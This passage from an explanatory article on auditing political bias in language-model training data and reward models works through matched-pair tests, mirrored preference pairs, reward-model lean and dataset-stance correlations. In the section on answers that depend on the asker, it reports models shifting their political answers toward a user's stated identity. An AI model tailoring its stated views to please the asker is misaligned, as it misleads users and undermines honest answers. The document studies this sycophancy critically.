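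Much of the inconsistency in two models came from rejecting a scenario's premise for only one of the two countries. Qwen3.5-122B did this in 22.3% of the pairs involving rivals, and the larger Qwen3.5-397B did so in 14.2%. No other model exceeded 2.8%. Without any premise rejections, the score of Qwen3.5-122B fell from 4.96 to 3.27.

Knowing which countries were involved seems to have affected which one the judge saw as favoured. Hiding the countries' names lowered the scores of rival pairs by only 0.25 points, but among pairs where the judge named a favoured country, the share favouring Israel fell from 78% to 50%. Abboud and colleagues note that the names may also carry legitimate information, so the drop doesn't prove that the judge is biased.

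### Three ways to use matched pairs on a dataset

These studies test finished models, but an auditor can use the same idea on training data. The easiest way to start is with prompts that already match. The auditor takes a political prompt, writes its reversal, and searches the dataset for the real prompt closest to it. Coders who can't see the responses then confirm that the two prompts ask for the same task, length and tone. The auditor then compares the chosen responses, or the example answers in an SFT dataset, on length, evidence and compliance.

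Real matches may be scarce and atypical. If conservative users tend to phrase their requests more aggressively, matching will leave out many of those requests. The responses may also come from different models, so a difference between them could reflect which model answered. Matching also discards the imbalance in the prompts themselves, so the auditor still has to report content asymmetry separately.

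Auditors can also compare refusals and hedging across matched prompts. Suppose an SFT dataset contains 300 matched pairs of prompts. The example answers refuse only the right-leaning request in 24 pairs, only the left-leaning one in 9, and both in 30. The refusal rates are 18% for the right and 13% for the left, so D is −5 points. McNemar's test gives

z = (24 − 9) / √(24 + 9) ≈ 2.6

A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. Hedging can be tested the same way, with a five-point rating instead of a yes or no.

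In preference data, the auditor should also compare how often a refusal is preferred to a compliant answer on each side. As with neutral responses, these labels can favour one side even when the responses themselves are balanced.

The most demanding approach is to rewrite a sampled preference pair with left and right swapped and have coders label both versions. Comparing the labels can separate a preference for one side from a preference for better answers, which isn't possible with the original labels alone.

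### A mirrored sample from dataset B

The invented dataset B from earlier had 1,000 contrast pairs, and annotators chose the left-leaning response in 70% of them. Suppose the responses in one pair answer the question "Should my state raise its minimum wage?" The left-leaning response is 150 words long and cites two studies. The right-leaning one is 90 words long and cites none. The annotator chose the left-leaning response, perhaps because of its politics or because of the studies.

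In the mirror image, the right-leaning response has 150 words and cites two studies, while the left-leaning one has 90 words and cites none. The auditor makes mirror images for 200 randomly sampled pairs. A model also paraphrases the originals so that coders can't recognise the new text by its style. Each coder labels only one version of a pair, doesn't know which version it is, and sees the responses in random order. Equal numbers of liberals and conservatives label each version.

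Suppose the coders choose as follows:

| | Left wins in the mirror image | Right wins in the mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Left wins in the original | 65 | 75 |
| Right wins in the original | 15 | 45 |

The left-leaning response won 140 of the 200 originals, or 70%, as in the full dataset. Its right-leaning counterpart, with the same length and evidence, won 120 of the 200 mirror images, or 60%. The estimator gives

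D = 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10

The differences are +1 in the 65 pairs where the left won both times, −1 in the 45 where the right won both times, and 0 in the rest. Their standard deviation is about 0.73, so the margin of error is

1.96 × 0.73 / √200 ≈ 0.10

Label asymmetry measures the distance from an even split, so the comparable figure is half of D, or 5 points, with a margin of about 5. The original labels had an asymmetry of 20 points, so about 15 of those points came from the left-leaning responses being better in ways unrelated to their politics. The remaining 5 could be a real preference for the left or chance. Halving the margin would take about 800 mirrored pairs.

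This result would largely rule out political favouritism by the annotators, but DPO on the original pairs would still raise the probability of left-leaning answers, because the better answers in those pairs are so often left-leaning.

### When reversing the politics changes the question

Swapping party names can turn a true statement into a false one. For example, a user might ask why no Republican voted for the final version of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health care law. The same question about Democrats has a false premise, since Democrats passed the law. A good response answers the first question and corrects the second, but a naive test would count this difference as bias.

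Abboud and colleagues found signs of this effect in their own data. When they told models to assume the stated facts were accurate, the inconsistency score fell by 1.08 points for Qwen3.5-122B and by 0.58 for Qwen3.5-397B. The models had apparently treated one version of some conflicts as less plausible than the other. A user who asks about the less plausible version still gets a worse analysis, but the remedy is to train models to accept hypothetical scenarios rather than to correct a preference for one country.

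An auditor can avoid the problem by writing text that has the same correct label whoever it is about. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, used sentences such as "Financial disclosures revealed that X maintained undisclosed business ties". The correct label is a conflict of interest, whichever politician's name replaces X. Across 984 politicians, models still rated right-wing politicians more harshly and left-wing ones more favourably. This is a cleaner test than swapping names in real events, but it suits classification better than essays. For essays, an auditor can invent two candidates who each have a party but no record.

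Some positions have no true opposite. The opposite of raising the minimum wage to $20 could be leaving it alone, lowering it or abolishing it, and a model will probably hedge more about abolishing it. The auditor could test all three and report the range, or use polls to find positions that are about equally popular. Amayuelas and colleagues dropped two topics, trust and political orientation, because arguments for and against them did not form two clear poles.

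Some of their remaining prompts have a similar problem. One template asks for a report "supporting" or "opposing" the topic itself. On gender, this produces a request for a report opposing gender equality, and few conservatives would describe their position that way. On climate change, it produces a request for a report opposing climate change, which sounds like an environmentalist's request. Gender and climate change are two of the three topics with the most uneven pairs, so the wording may explain part of the unevenness.

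Matched pairs are hardest to use when the evidence favours one side. Anthropic's grader scores each response partly on how well it supports its argument with statistics and expert testimony. If one user asks for the case that humans are warming the climate and another asks for the case that they aren't, an honest model will have much less evidence to offer the second user. Equal scores would require the model to leave out good evidence or invent some. Baron and Jost raised the same objection in another setting, and it is correct for factual claims. Auditors should grade factual claims for accuracy and keep matched pairs for questions of policy and values.

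Most policy questions depend partly on evidence, which may not support both sides equally. Whether to raise the minimum wage, for example, depends partly on how many jobs a rise would cost. A fairer test would have experts from each side list the sound evidence for their position before anyone sees the responses. If the experts list eight good points for one side and four for the other, a model that includes six of the eight and three of the four has covered 75% of each side's case. A grader who only counted points would record six against three and wrongly conclude that the model favoured the first side.

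## What reward models reveal about the preferences they were trained on

Matched statements can also test a reward model. It gives a score to any text, so an auditor can run thousands of left-leaning and right-leaning statements through it and compare the scores, without having to find political pairs in the training data. If the left-leaning statements score higher, it is tempting to reason as follows:

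1. A reward model summarises the preferences in its training data.
2. This reward model scores left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones.
3. Therefore the data favour the left.

Even if this reasoning is sound, it can only reveal asymmetry in the labels. The invented dataset A contains far more left-leaning than right-leaning text, but its labels are split evenly between the two sides, so a reward model that fit them perfectly would have no lean. In dataset B, the left-leaning response was preferred in 70% of contrast pairs, so a model that fit those labels perfectly would score left-leaning responses higher by log(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85.

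### TwinViews and three open reward models

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write TwinViews, a collection of 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. The two statements in each pair are on the same topic and similar in style and length. MIT News' account of the work, *Study*, gives the example of a pair on paid family leave, with one statement in favor of requiring it by law and the other in favor of leaving it to employers.

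Fulay and colleagues scored the statements with three open reward models: a small one from OpenAssistant, a 3-billion-parameter one from the RAFT project, and the 13-billion-parameter UltraRM. For each model, they calculated an effect size by dividing the difference between the two sides' mean scores by the pooled standard deviation. All three models leaned left, and the larger ones leaned further. But the models also differed in training data and methods, so size may not be the reason.

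A regression across the three models estimated an overall gap of −0.516 between right-leaning and left-leaning statements, plus an adjustment for each topic. Adding the two gives the gap for that topic:

| Topic | Gap in reward, right minus left |
|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 |
| Animal rights | −1.36 |
| Infrastructure | −1.08 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 |
| Labor unions | −0.67 |
| Minimum wage | −0.60 |
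| Immigration | −0.35 |
| Taxation | +0.13 |

Right-leaning statements scored higher on only one of the 15 listed topics, taxation. The taxation gap is the sum of two coefficients with standard errors of 0.14 and 0.18, so the true gap could easily be zero.

These gaps are in raw reward units, which are hard to compare across models. Ghazaryan and Dönmez note in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) that every reward model has its own scale. A regression that pools three models gives the most influence to the one with the widest range of scores. Ghazaryan and Dönmez instead take the share p of pairs in which one side scores higher and convert it to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). If the left-leaning statement scores higher in 60% of pairs, the log-odds are 0.41, and multiplying all the model's scores by ten doesn't change them.

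The share of pairs in which a reward model scores the left-leaning statement higher measures only how consistent the model's lean is, not the share of labels that favoured the left. A model that had learned a 60–40 preference for the left exactly would score the left-leaning statement higher in every pair.

The statements may also give the left an advantage. One TwinViews pair contrasts support for equal rights for LGBTQ+ people with the view that LGBTQ+ rights undermine traditional values. A reward model that penalises hostility towards minorities would prefer the left-leaning statement, whatever it had learned about taxes or guns. Fulay and colleagues checked the statements' politics with two language models. GPT-3.5 classified nearly all of a sample of 300 pairs correctly, but a small Gemma model gave left-leaning statements an average 81% probability of being liberal and right-leaning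 ones only a 65% probability of being conservative. The statements therefore mostly have the intended political leaning, but the two sides may not be equally clear or equally moderate.

The question that precedes a statement can matter just as much. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested reward models on pairs of acceptable and unacceptable actions. A 70-billion-parameter model preferred the acceptable action in 39% of pairs when the question was generic and in 99.6% when the prompt specified what kind of action to describe. Anyone using TwinViews should try several questions and check whether the political lean persists.

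### How closely a reward model follows its labels

Reward models are imperfect records of the labels they train on. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) compared two OpenAssistant reward models on 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF. The first had trained on three other datasets and agreed with 57% of the HH-RLHF labels. The second had trained on those three and HH-RLHF, and agreed with 74%, so it still preferred the rejected response in 26% of pairs. In about 8% of pairs, the first model agreed with the annotator and the second didn't.

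Many of these failures probably reflect noisy labels. GPT-4 Turbo, judging helpfulness and harmlessness, agreed with the annotators on 86% of the pairs where both reward models agreed with them, but on only 34% of the pairs where both disagreed. If an annotator clicked the wrong button, a reward model that doesn't reproduce the error summarises people's preferences better than one that does.

A more serious problem is that reward models can exaggerate accidental patterns. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined superficial features that reward models overvalue, such as verbosity, and found that on average these features had a correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. The models favoured features that people mildly disliked, which the paper traces to artefacts in the training data. A political lean could arise in a similar way. If left-leaning responses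 in a dataset happened to be better organised, a reward model might learn to reward left-leaning language along with good organisation.

### A left lean from non-political facts

Fulay and colleagues also trained reward models on four collections of true and false statements with almost no political content: TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit common falsehoods; FEVER, which covers people, places and other entities in Wikipedia; SciQ, a set of science questions; and 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini. The true statement was always the chosen response. Examples include the true statement that the British Museum is in London and the false statement that the Danube is the longest river in Africa.

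The researchers searched the datasets for political keywords, read the matches, and removed the examples that involved politics. These made up about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each of the other datasets. The researchers then trained Pythia language models of three sizes on each dataset, using five random splits of the data for each combination of model size and dataset.

In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, left-leaning TwinViews statements got higher average rewards than right-leaning ones. If each combination were a fair coin toss, left-leaning statements would score higher in at least 11 of them about 0.3% of the time. But the models had the same pretraining data and scored the same test statements, so this is much weaker evidence than 12 independent results would be.

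The reward models' lean could have come from style. If words such as "not" were more common in both false and right-leaning statements, a reward model could learn to penalise those words without learning anything about politics. To check, Fulay and colleagues trained a simple classifier that only counts phrases of up to three words. It showed a similar lean after training on the facts that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote, but its results on the other three datasets had no clear relationship to the reward models' lean. Word choice therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the result, though a phrase count could miss subtler features, such as a measured tone.

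A left lean in a reward model is not enough to show that its training data contain a political preference. The reward models trained on facts leaned furthest left on labor unions (a gap of −0.23) and leaned right on the death penalty (+0.15). The three-step inference would imply that whoever labelled these facts about rivers and museums favours labor unions. Whether rewarding accuracy itself favours one side is a separate question.

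Larger Pythia models usually leaned further left, although every size was trained on the same examples, so the examples alone can't explain the increase. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend when they compared chatbots' answers with the positions of German political parties.

### Inheritance from pretraining

Developers usually build a reward model by adding an output layer that produces a score to a pretrained language model, so the reward model could inherit a lean from pretraining. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* found that base models' policy recommendations were already mostly left-leaning, though less strongly than those of chatbots. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) found a pattern in a base model's internal activity that separates the two parties and that remained after further training made the model's answers neutral. However,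 Fulay and colleagues cite earlier research in which base models leaned further right than fine-tuned ones, so pretraining is a plausible but not established source of the lean.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested this inheritance directly, using psychological values instead of left and right. They started from an odd result in earlier work. Two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data gave their highest scores to different answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

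To see how general this was, Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models with a validated dictionary of two kinds of words. Agency words, such as "success" and "ability", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "family" and "friendship", concern relationships. Across 27 versions of the question, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing.

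The underlying language models differed in the same way. Christian and colleagues compared the probability p that Gemma gives a word with the probability q that Llama gives it:

score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

The first factor keeps words that neither model would use from dominating the list. If Gemma gives a word a probability of 0.4 and Llama gives it 0.8, the score is 0.42. If Gemma gives it one in a billion and Llama gives it one in a million, the score is almost zero, even though Llama's probability is a thousand times higher. In a comparison of small versions of the two models, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 words and word fragments. "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol.

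Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They held the preference pairs, number of passes through the data, learning rate, batch size and loss function constant, so that only the starting model differed. They did this with about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork collection and with samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from the Unified Feedback collection.

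On the Skywork data, the difference between the two reward models was largest at the start of training. It shrank as training raised the scores of agency words in the Gemma-based model and communion words in the Llama-based one, but it stopped shrinking about a third of the way through and never disappeared. Across all the runs, the source of the data had little effect, but the amount mattered. Overcoming most of the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs.

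Even that amount wasn't always enough. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from the other two after training on about 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models differed strikingly from each other after more than 630,000 pairs. However, that team's training method is designed to preserve some of the starting model's abilities, and it may also preserve the model's values.

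An inherited political lean could take more data to overcome, because few preference pairs concern politics. If political text were as rare as it is in Olmo 2's DPO data, 100,000 pairs would include only about 2,100 political ones, and even fewer contrast pairs.

With a second dictionary, Llama-based models favoured words about authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. Psychologists usually associate care and fairness with liberals and the other three with conservatives, so each family favoured a mixture of the two. These experiments therefore don't show that either family is to the right of the other.

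In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained seven base models on the same collection of legal advice from Reddit, then put "I am a woman" or "I am a man" in front of identical answers. The reward model built on Llama 2 7B scored the "woman" version higher about 90% of the time. All seven models were strongly affected by such prefixes, which might seem to implicate the data they shared, and Kumar and colleagues conclude that the bias came from that data.

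The conclusion may be right, but agreement between base models can't establish it, because models trained on much of the same web text could have inherited the same bias. Each model's summary figure also averages the size of the preference regardless of direction, so two models could have similar figures while favouring different sexes.

### Which groups' survey answers reward models favour

The scores can also be compared with public opinion. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, ran 493 questions from American opinion surveys through seven open reward models. For each question, Elle scored every possible answer and turned the scores into percentages:

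share of answer a = exp(score of a) / sum of exp(score) over all answers

Elle then measured how close these percentages were to the answers of 60 demographic groups. A value of 1 means the two distributions are identical, and 0 means they are as far apart as possible.

Agreement depended much more on the reward model than on the group. On a second set of questions, from PRISM, agreement with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 for the Beaver model to 0.930 for an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia. But the reward models' rankings of which groups they matched best were largely similar, with an average correlation of 0.67 across all groups in the American surveys. The best matches were people from the South and people with less formal education, while groups with more extreme political views were among the worst.

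This doesn't look like the left lean in TwinViews, but the method may explain part of the difference. Suppose a reward model gives both answers to a yes-or-no question the same score. Its percentages are 50–50, so it perfectly matches an evenly divided group but scores only 0.6 against a group that splits 90–10. Such a model will always seem closest to the groups whose members disagree most, so it will tend to seem further from people with extreme political views, who tend to agree with one another.

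Differences in the scale of the scores could also explain why the choice of model matters so much. Scores of 1.0 and 0.6 become 60% and 40%. If another reward model ranks every answer the same way but its scores are ten times larger, the percentages become 98% and 2%. The two models would then differ greatly in their measured agreement with the public, although neither is more left-wing. Scale affects the rankings of groups less than the agreement values, but the source of a preference still can't be identified from the rankings, because the seven models differ in both their data and their base models.

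### Separating the labels from the base model

To find out what the political labels contribute to a reward model's lean, an auditor has to train new reward models and change one thing at a time. The auditor can train several base models on the same dataset, then one base model on several datasets, to see how much the lean depends on the base model and how much on the data. Training on shuffled labels shows what lean appears when the labels contain no preference.

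Shuffling every label would be too crude, because the reward model would then learn nothing useful and its lean would depend largely on the random starting values of its output layer. The comparison would also mislead an auditor about Fulay and colleagues' facts. The real labels would produce a left lean and the shuffled ones probably wouldn't, so the auditor would blame the labels, though none of them concerned politics.

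It is better to randomly swap the chosen and rejected responses only in the political pairs. The reward model can still learn from the other pairs to prefer accurate and polite answers, and any lean that results from those preferences or from pretraining will appear with both the real and the shuffled political labels.

Suppose datasets A and B each grow to 10,000 political pairs in the same proportions as before, and the auditor adds the same 90,000 non-political pairs to both. The auditor trains three base models on each version and records how often the left-leaning statement in a TwinViews pair scores higher. The results might look like this:

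| Base model | A, real labels | A, political labels shuffled | B, real labels | B, political labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 1 | 62% | 61% | 75% | 60% |
| Base 2 | 54% | 55% | 70% | 54% |
| Base 3 | 48% | 48% | 66% | 49% |

Someone who tested only Base 1 on A and Base 3 on B would get 62% and 66%, and might conclude that both datasets favour the left by similar amounts. The effect of the political labels is instead

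average over base models of [log-odds with real labels − log-odds with shuffled labels]

The difference is 0.00 for A and 0.69 for B, which means that the real labels in B double the odds that a left-leaning statement scores higher. Only this difference should count as evidence about the political labels. It could still reflect the quality of the left-leaning responses in B rather than their politics, so the audit also needs mirrored pairs.

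Each combination needs several training runs, because two runs on the same data can give different results. If the percentages vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, five runs with real labels and five with shuffled ones give a margin of error of

1.96 × 4 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 5 points

for each base model. The whole design takes 3 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 60 runs. Fulay and colleagues' experiments also took 60 runs and used about 20 hours on a graphics processor, though training on 100,000 pairs would take longer. Using a small sample to save time would be a mistake, since Christian and colleagues found that inherited differences are largest when there is little preference data.

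A rougher comparison for HH-RLHF requires no new training. Revel and colleagues compared two OpenAssistant models, the earlier of which was not trained on HH-RLHF. The later one appears to be the model that Fulay and colleagues found to lean left. Running TwinViews on both would show whether the lean grew after HH-RLHF was added to the training data, but it would not isolate the effect of the political labels. The extra reward for harmless text rose from −0.85 in the earlier model to 2.09 in the later one, so a leftward shift might come from labels against offensive replies instead of labels about taxes or guns.

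## Correlation between training data and model stances

To look for a link between a dataset's politics and a chatbot's, Ceron and colleagues measured which policies the training documents supported and which the model supported. Across eight policy issues, they found an average correlation of 0.88 between the two. This is much weaker evidence of a link than it seems, because in this test almost any left-leaning model would correlate strongly with almost any left-leaning dataset, including datasets it never trained on.

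### How researchers measure a model's stance

Many studies give models questionnaires written for people. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements to agree or disagree with. The Pew Research Center's surveys include far more questions, and researchers can compare a model's answers with those of Democrats and Republicans.

Other studies use voting-advice applications, websites that match voters with parties by asking about a few dozen policies. Exler and colleagues used Germany's Wahl-O-Mat. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) wanted more items, so in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* they had models vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary motions. The models mostly voted like centrist and left-leaning parties.

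Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, found that prompt phrasing significantly affected models' scores, while the usual text-generation settings had little effect. Careful studies therefore ask about each policy in several paraphrases and include negated versions. A model that agrees with every statement will agree both that childcare should be free and that it shouldn't be, and the two answers cancel out.

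Questionnaires also force a choice that users rarely ask for. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 open-ended prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. A model grades each response for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst scores for two older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

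This is closer to ordinary use, but the score measures the amount of bias, not its direction. A chatbot that amplified only conservative views could get the same score as one that amplified only liberal views. To compare a chatbot's bias with the politics of its training data, researchers need a measure that distinguishes the two.

### Answers that depend on the asker

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether models give the same answers to everyone. In April 2026 they put questions from the Political Compass Test and two Pew instruments to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and collected 30,990 responses. Some prompts began with a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," but the questions stayed the same.

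For the 500 Pew questions that divide the parties most, they counted how often each model's answer was closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans':

| Asker's stated identity | Share of answers closer to Democrats (range across six models) |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Törnberg and Schimmel also measured how far the answers moved along each question's response scale. The average shift was 0.081 towards a conservative asker and 0.010 towards a progressive one. The rightward shift was about eight times as large, but the exact ratio isn't very meaningful because a small change in the 0.010 figure would change it a lot. The table shows a clear difference but a smaller ratio, with rightward shifts of 28 to 62 percentage points and leftward shifts of 10 to 17. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025)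 found a similar asymmetry when models took on personas, with stronger responses to right-authoritarian cues than to left-libertarian ones.

The simplest explanation is that models already close to Democrats have little room to move further left. Törnberg and Schimmel add that models may treat an asker as progressive by default. When asked which answer the person wanted to hear, the models named the Democratic option 75% of the time if the asker gave no identity and 87% if the asker was a progressive Democrat. They usually took the unidentified asker for a researcher or pollster.

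However, the left lean didn't depend on that assumption alone. On the 30 most partisan questions, presenting the asker as an ordinary American, a student or a retiree moved answers by at most 0.035, compared with 0.47 for a conservative Republican. So a model's default lean is real, at least on forced-choice questions, but a single score can't describe how it answers every user. The score reflects the model's general tendency, its adjustment to the presumed asker and the mix of questions. On the Political Compass Test, for example, 36 statements are right-leaning and 20 are left-leaning, so a model that tends to agree will score further right.

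OpenAI's results seem to conflict with this, since charged liberal prompts pulled its models furthest from objectivity, but both results can be true. On the Political Compass Test, GPT-5 moved from about −1.07 to +0.47 for a conservative asker, a large shift that left it closer to zero than where it started. A liberal prompt could cause a much smaller shift and still leave the model further from neutral.

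A model's stance can reverse when a user mentions being a Republican. The training data stay the same, so the correlation between the stance and the data could reverse too. An auditor should also check preference pairs in which the user reveals a political identity. If annotators usually chose the response that agreed with the user, training on those pairs could make a model adapt its stance to the user, even if annotators chose left-leaning and right-leaning responses equally often.

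### Eight policy issues in models and documents

Ceron and colleagues measured models' stances with 239 statements from voting-advice applications in seven European countries. Each statement had six versions: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a version with the opposite meaning. They combined these with 12 sets of instructions and drew 30 answers to each combination, which makes 6 × 12 × 30 = 2,160 answers per statement. The stance of model m on policy p is

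stance = (1 / |J_p|) × Σ_j a_pj × r_mj

J_p is the set of statements about the policy that the model answered, and |J_p| is the number of statements in that set. The value a_pj is +1 if agreeing with statement j supports the policy and −1 if agreeing opposes it. The value r_mj is the model's average response to statement j, from −1 (always disagrees) to +1 (always agrees). If a model supports free childcare in 1,620 of 2,160 answers and opposes it in the other 540, its average is 0.5.

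For a dataset, a language model first labelled documents as supporting, opposing or neutral on each policy. The dataset's stance is then

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S and O are the numbers of supporting and opposing documents. In RefinedWeb, 2,044 documents supported a liberal society and 641 opposed it, so the stance is 0.52.

The researchers then correlated the two sets of scores across the eight issues:

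| Model | Dataset | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3 after SFT | SFT data | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 after DPO | DPO data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 final chat model | DPO data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

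The average correlation is 0.88, but five of the seven rows describe versions of the same model. Each correlation is computed from only eight points, so the intervals are wide and a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant. Pythia's doesn't, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to its many invalid answers. The rise from 0.91 before fine-tuning to 0.96 after SFT could easily be due to chance.

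### Why almost any left-leaning model would match

The left usually supports four of the eight policies and opposes the other four. A left-leaning dataset and a left-leaning model therefore both have positive scores on the four policies the left supports and negative scores on the rest, which alone produces a high correlation.

The table compares RefinedWeb with two hypothetical models. The first leans left equally strongly on every issue. The second also leans left on every issue, but it leans least where RefinedWeb leans most, and vice versa.

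| Policy | RefinedWeb | Uniform model | Reversed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | +0.59 | +1 | +0.09 |
| Liberal society | +0.52 | +1 | +0.13 |
| Social welfare | +0.36 | +1 | +0.41 |
| Open foreign policy | +0.21 | +1 | +0.49 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.09 | −1 | −0.59 |
| Law and order | −0.13 | −1 | −0.52 |
| Restrictive financial policy | −0.41 | −1 | −0.36 |
| Liberal economic policy | −0.49 | −1 | −0.21 |
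| Correlation with RefinedWeb | | 0.91 | 0.66 |

The uniform model's correlation is higher than Falcon's actual 0.88, even though its answers contain no information about which issues RefinedWeb leans on. The reversed model's correlation matches Pythia's 0.66 with the Pile, although its pattern across issues is as wrong as a consistently left-leaning model's can be.

A better test would reverse the signs for the four policies that the right supports, so that a higher score always means further left. The correlation would then show whether a model leans further left on the issues where its data do. The reversed model's correlation would fall from 0.66 to −0.97.

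Even with this test, it would be hard to link a model to its own training data, because the pretraining datasets are so similar. Their stances correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997, and still at 0.98 after the sign change.

Correlations over the same eight issues also limit one another. If Falcon's correlation with RefinedWeb is r₁ and RefinedWeb's with the Pile is r₂, then Falcon's correlation with the Pile must lie within

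r₁r₂ ± √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)]

With r₁ = 0.88 and r₂ = 0.997, Falcon's correlation with the Pile is between about 0.84 and 0.91. This is higher than Pythia's, although Pythia trained on the Pile and Falcon trained on RefinedWeb. Pythia's invalid answers probably explain much of the gap, but a model can correlate highly with a dataset it didn't train on.

### What was already there before fine-tuning

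Olmo 3's base model took the same side as the later versions on each issue before any fine-tuning, so the SFT data can't have caused the base model's stances. The 0.96 correlation between the SFT data and the SFT model could instead have a common source, since many of the example answers came from GPT-4.1, which presumably learned from web text similar to Olmo 3's.

Fine-tuning could still have made an existing lean stronger. The SFT data contain about six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, and their stances were significantly stronger than those of the pretraining data on five of the eight issues. Correlation can't detect such an effect because it ignores scale. If SFT doubled all of a model's stances, their correlation with any dataset would stay the same. The stances did vary in strength between versions of Olmo 3, but base models often fail to follow instructions, so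 an increase after SFT could partly mean that the model had learned to answer the question.

The DPO data leaned significantly more against law-and-order policies than the pretraining data did, but Ceron and colleagues found only a very weak stance on these policies in Olmo 3, including after DPO. If the model simply absorbed the stances in its DPO data, it should have moved toward opposing them. But DPO would have little effect here if the chosen and rejected responses usually both opposed tougher policing.

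*The Neutral Mask* compared the base and chat versions of another model, Llama 3.1 8B, using 84 unfinished sentences. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and called abortion access "a right, not a privilege". The chat version responded to political prompts with neutral descriptions or arguments from several sides. The paper also used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to develop a measure of partisan content in the models' internal activity. This measure varied less than a quarter as widely in the chat version as in the base model. It was developed on the chat version, so its values for the base model don't show which side that model favours.

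In these open-ended responses, fine-tuning seems to have masked partisan tendencies from pretraining. The paper argues that questionnaires may show a left lean partly because they don't let the model give a balanced answer. The same fine-tuning could therefore look neutral in an open-ended test and left-leaning in a forced-choice one. However, the study covers only one small model, and Llama's developers may have pursued neutrality more deliberately than other developers.

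### Supreme Court cases

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) used more data points and had a useful comparison group. It covered 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty, for which an earlier survey had recorded whether Americans agreed with each ruling. Eight models answered the same questions 30 times per case. The study then searched five pretraining datasets for documents about each case, and Llama 3 70B rated how strongly each document supported the ruling, from 1 to 5.

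The stances of two versions of an early Olmo model had correlations of 0.63 and 0.57 with those in Dolma, their pretraining data. With 32 cases, the 95% interval for the higher correlation is roughly 0.36 to 0.80. Both versions' stances correlated significantly more with those in Dolma than with the opinions of the public, Democrats or Republicans.

If the models and documents matched only because both leaned left, the models should have matched Democrats about as closely. The result therefore suggests a more specific resemblance between models and web text than the eight-issue correlation can show. The pattern was not clear for Llama 3 70B, which correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, a stand-in for its unpublished training data, and at 0.48 with Democrats. That difference could easily be chance.

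The study doesn't show that a model's stances resemble its own training data in particular. Most of the models, including GPT-4o, correlated significantly with Dolma, RedPajama and a third dataset, OSCAR, whether or not they had trained on them. The three datasets were highly correlated with one another. Using Llama to rate the documents may also have inflated the correlations, if its own opinions affected the ratings and other models share those opinions.

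Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between the Olmo models' stances and their fine-tuning data. But only 15 of the 32 cases had relevant documents in the SFT data, and only 10 had any in the preference data, so they could easily have missed a real relationship.

### The C4 corpus

*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examined 15 political topics in C4, a large collection of web text that developers used to train older models such as T5. A language model rated documents while adopting different political personas, to reduce the influence of any single viewpoint. The study found strong left-leaning patterns on subjects such as gender equality and abortion, but a fairly even balance on economic ones. It also compared C4's stances with those of newer models. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a company's summary of the study, gives these results:

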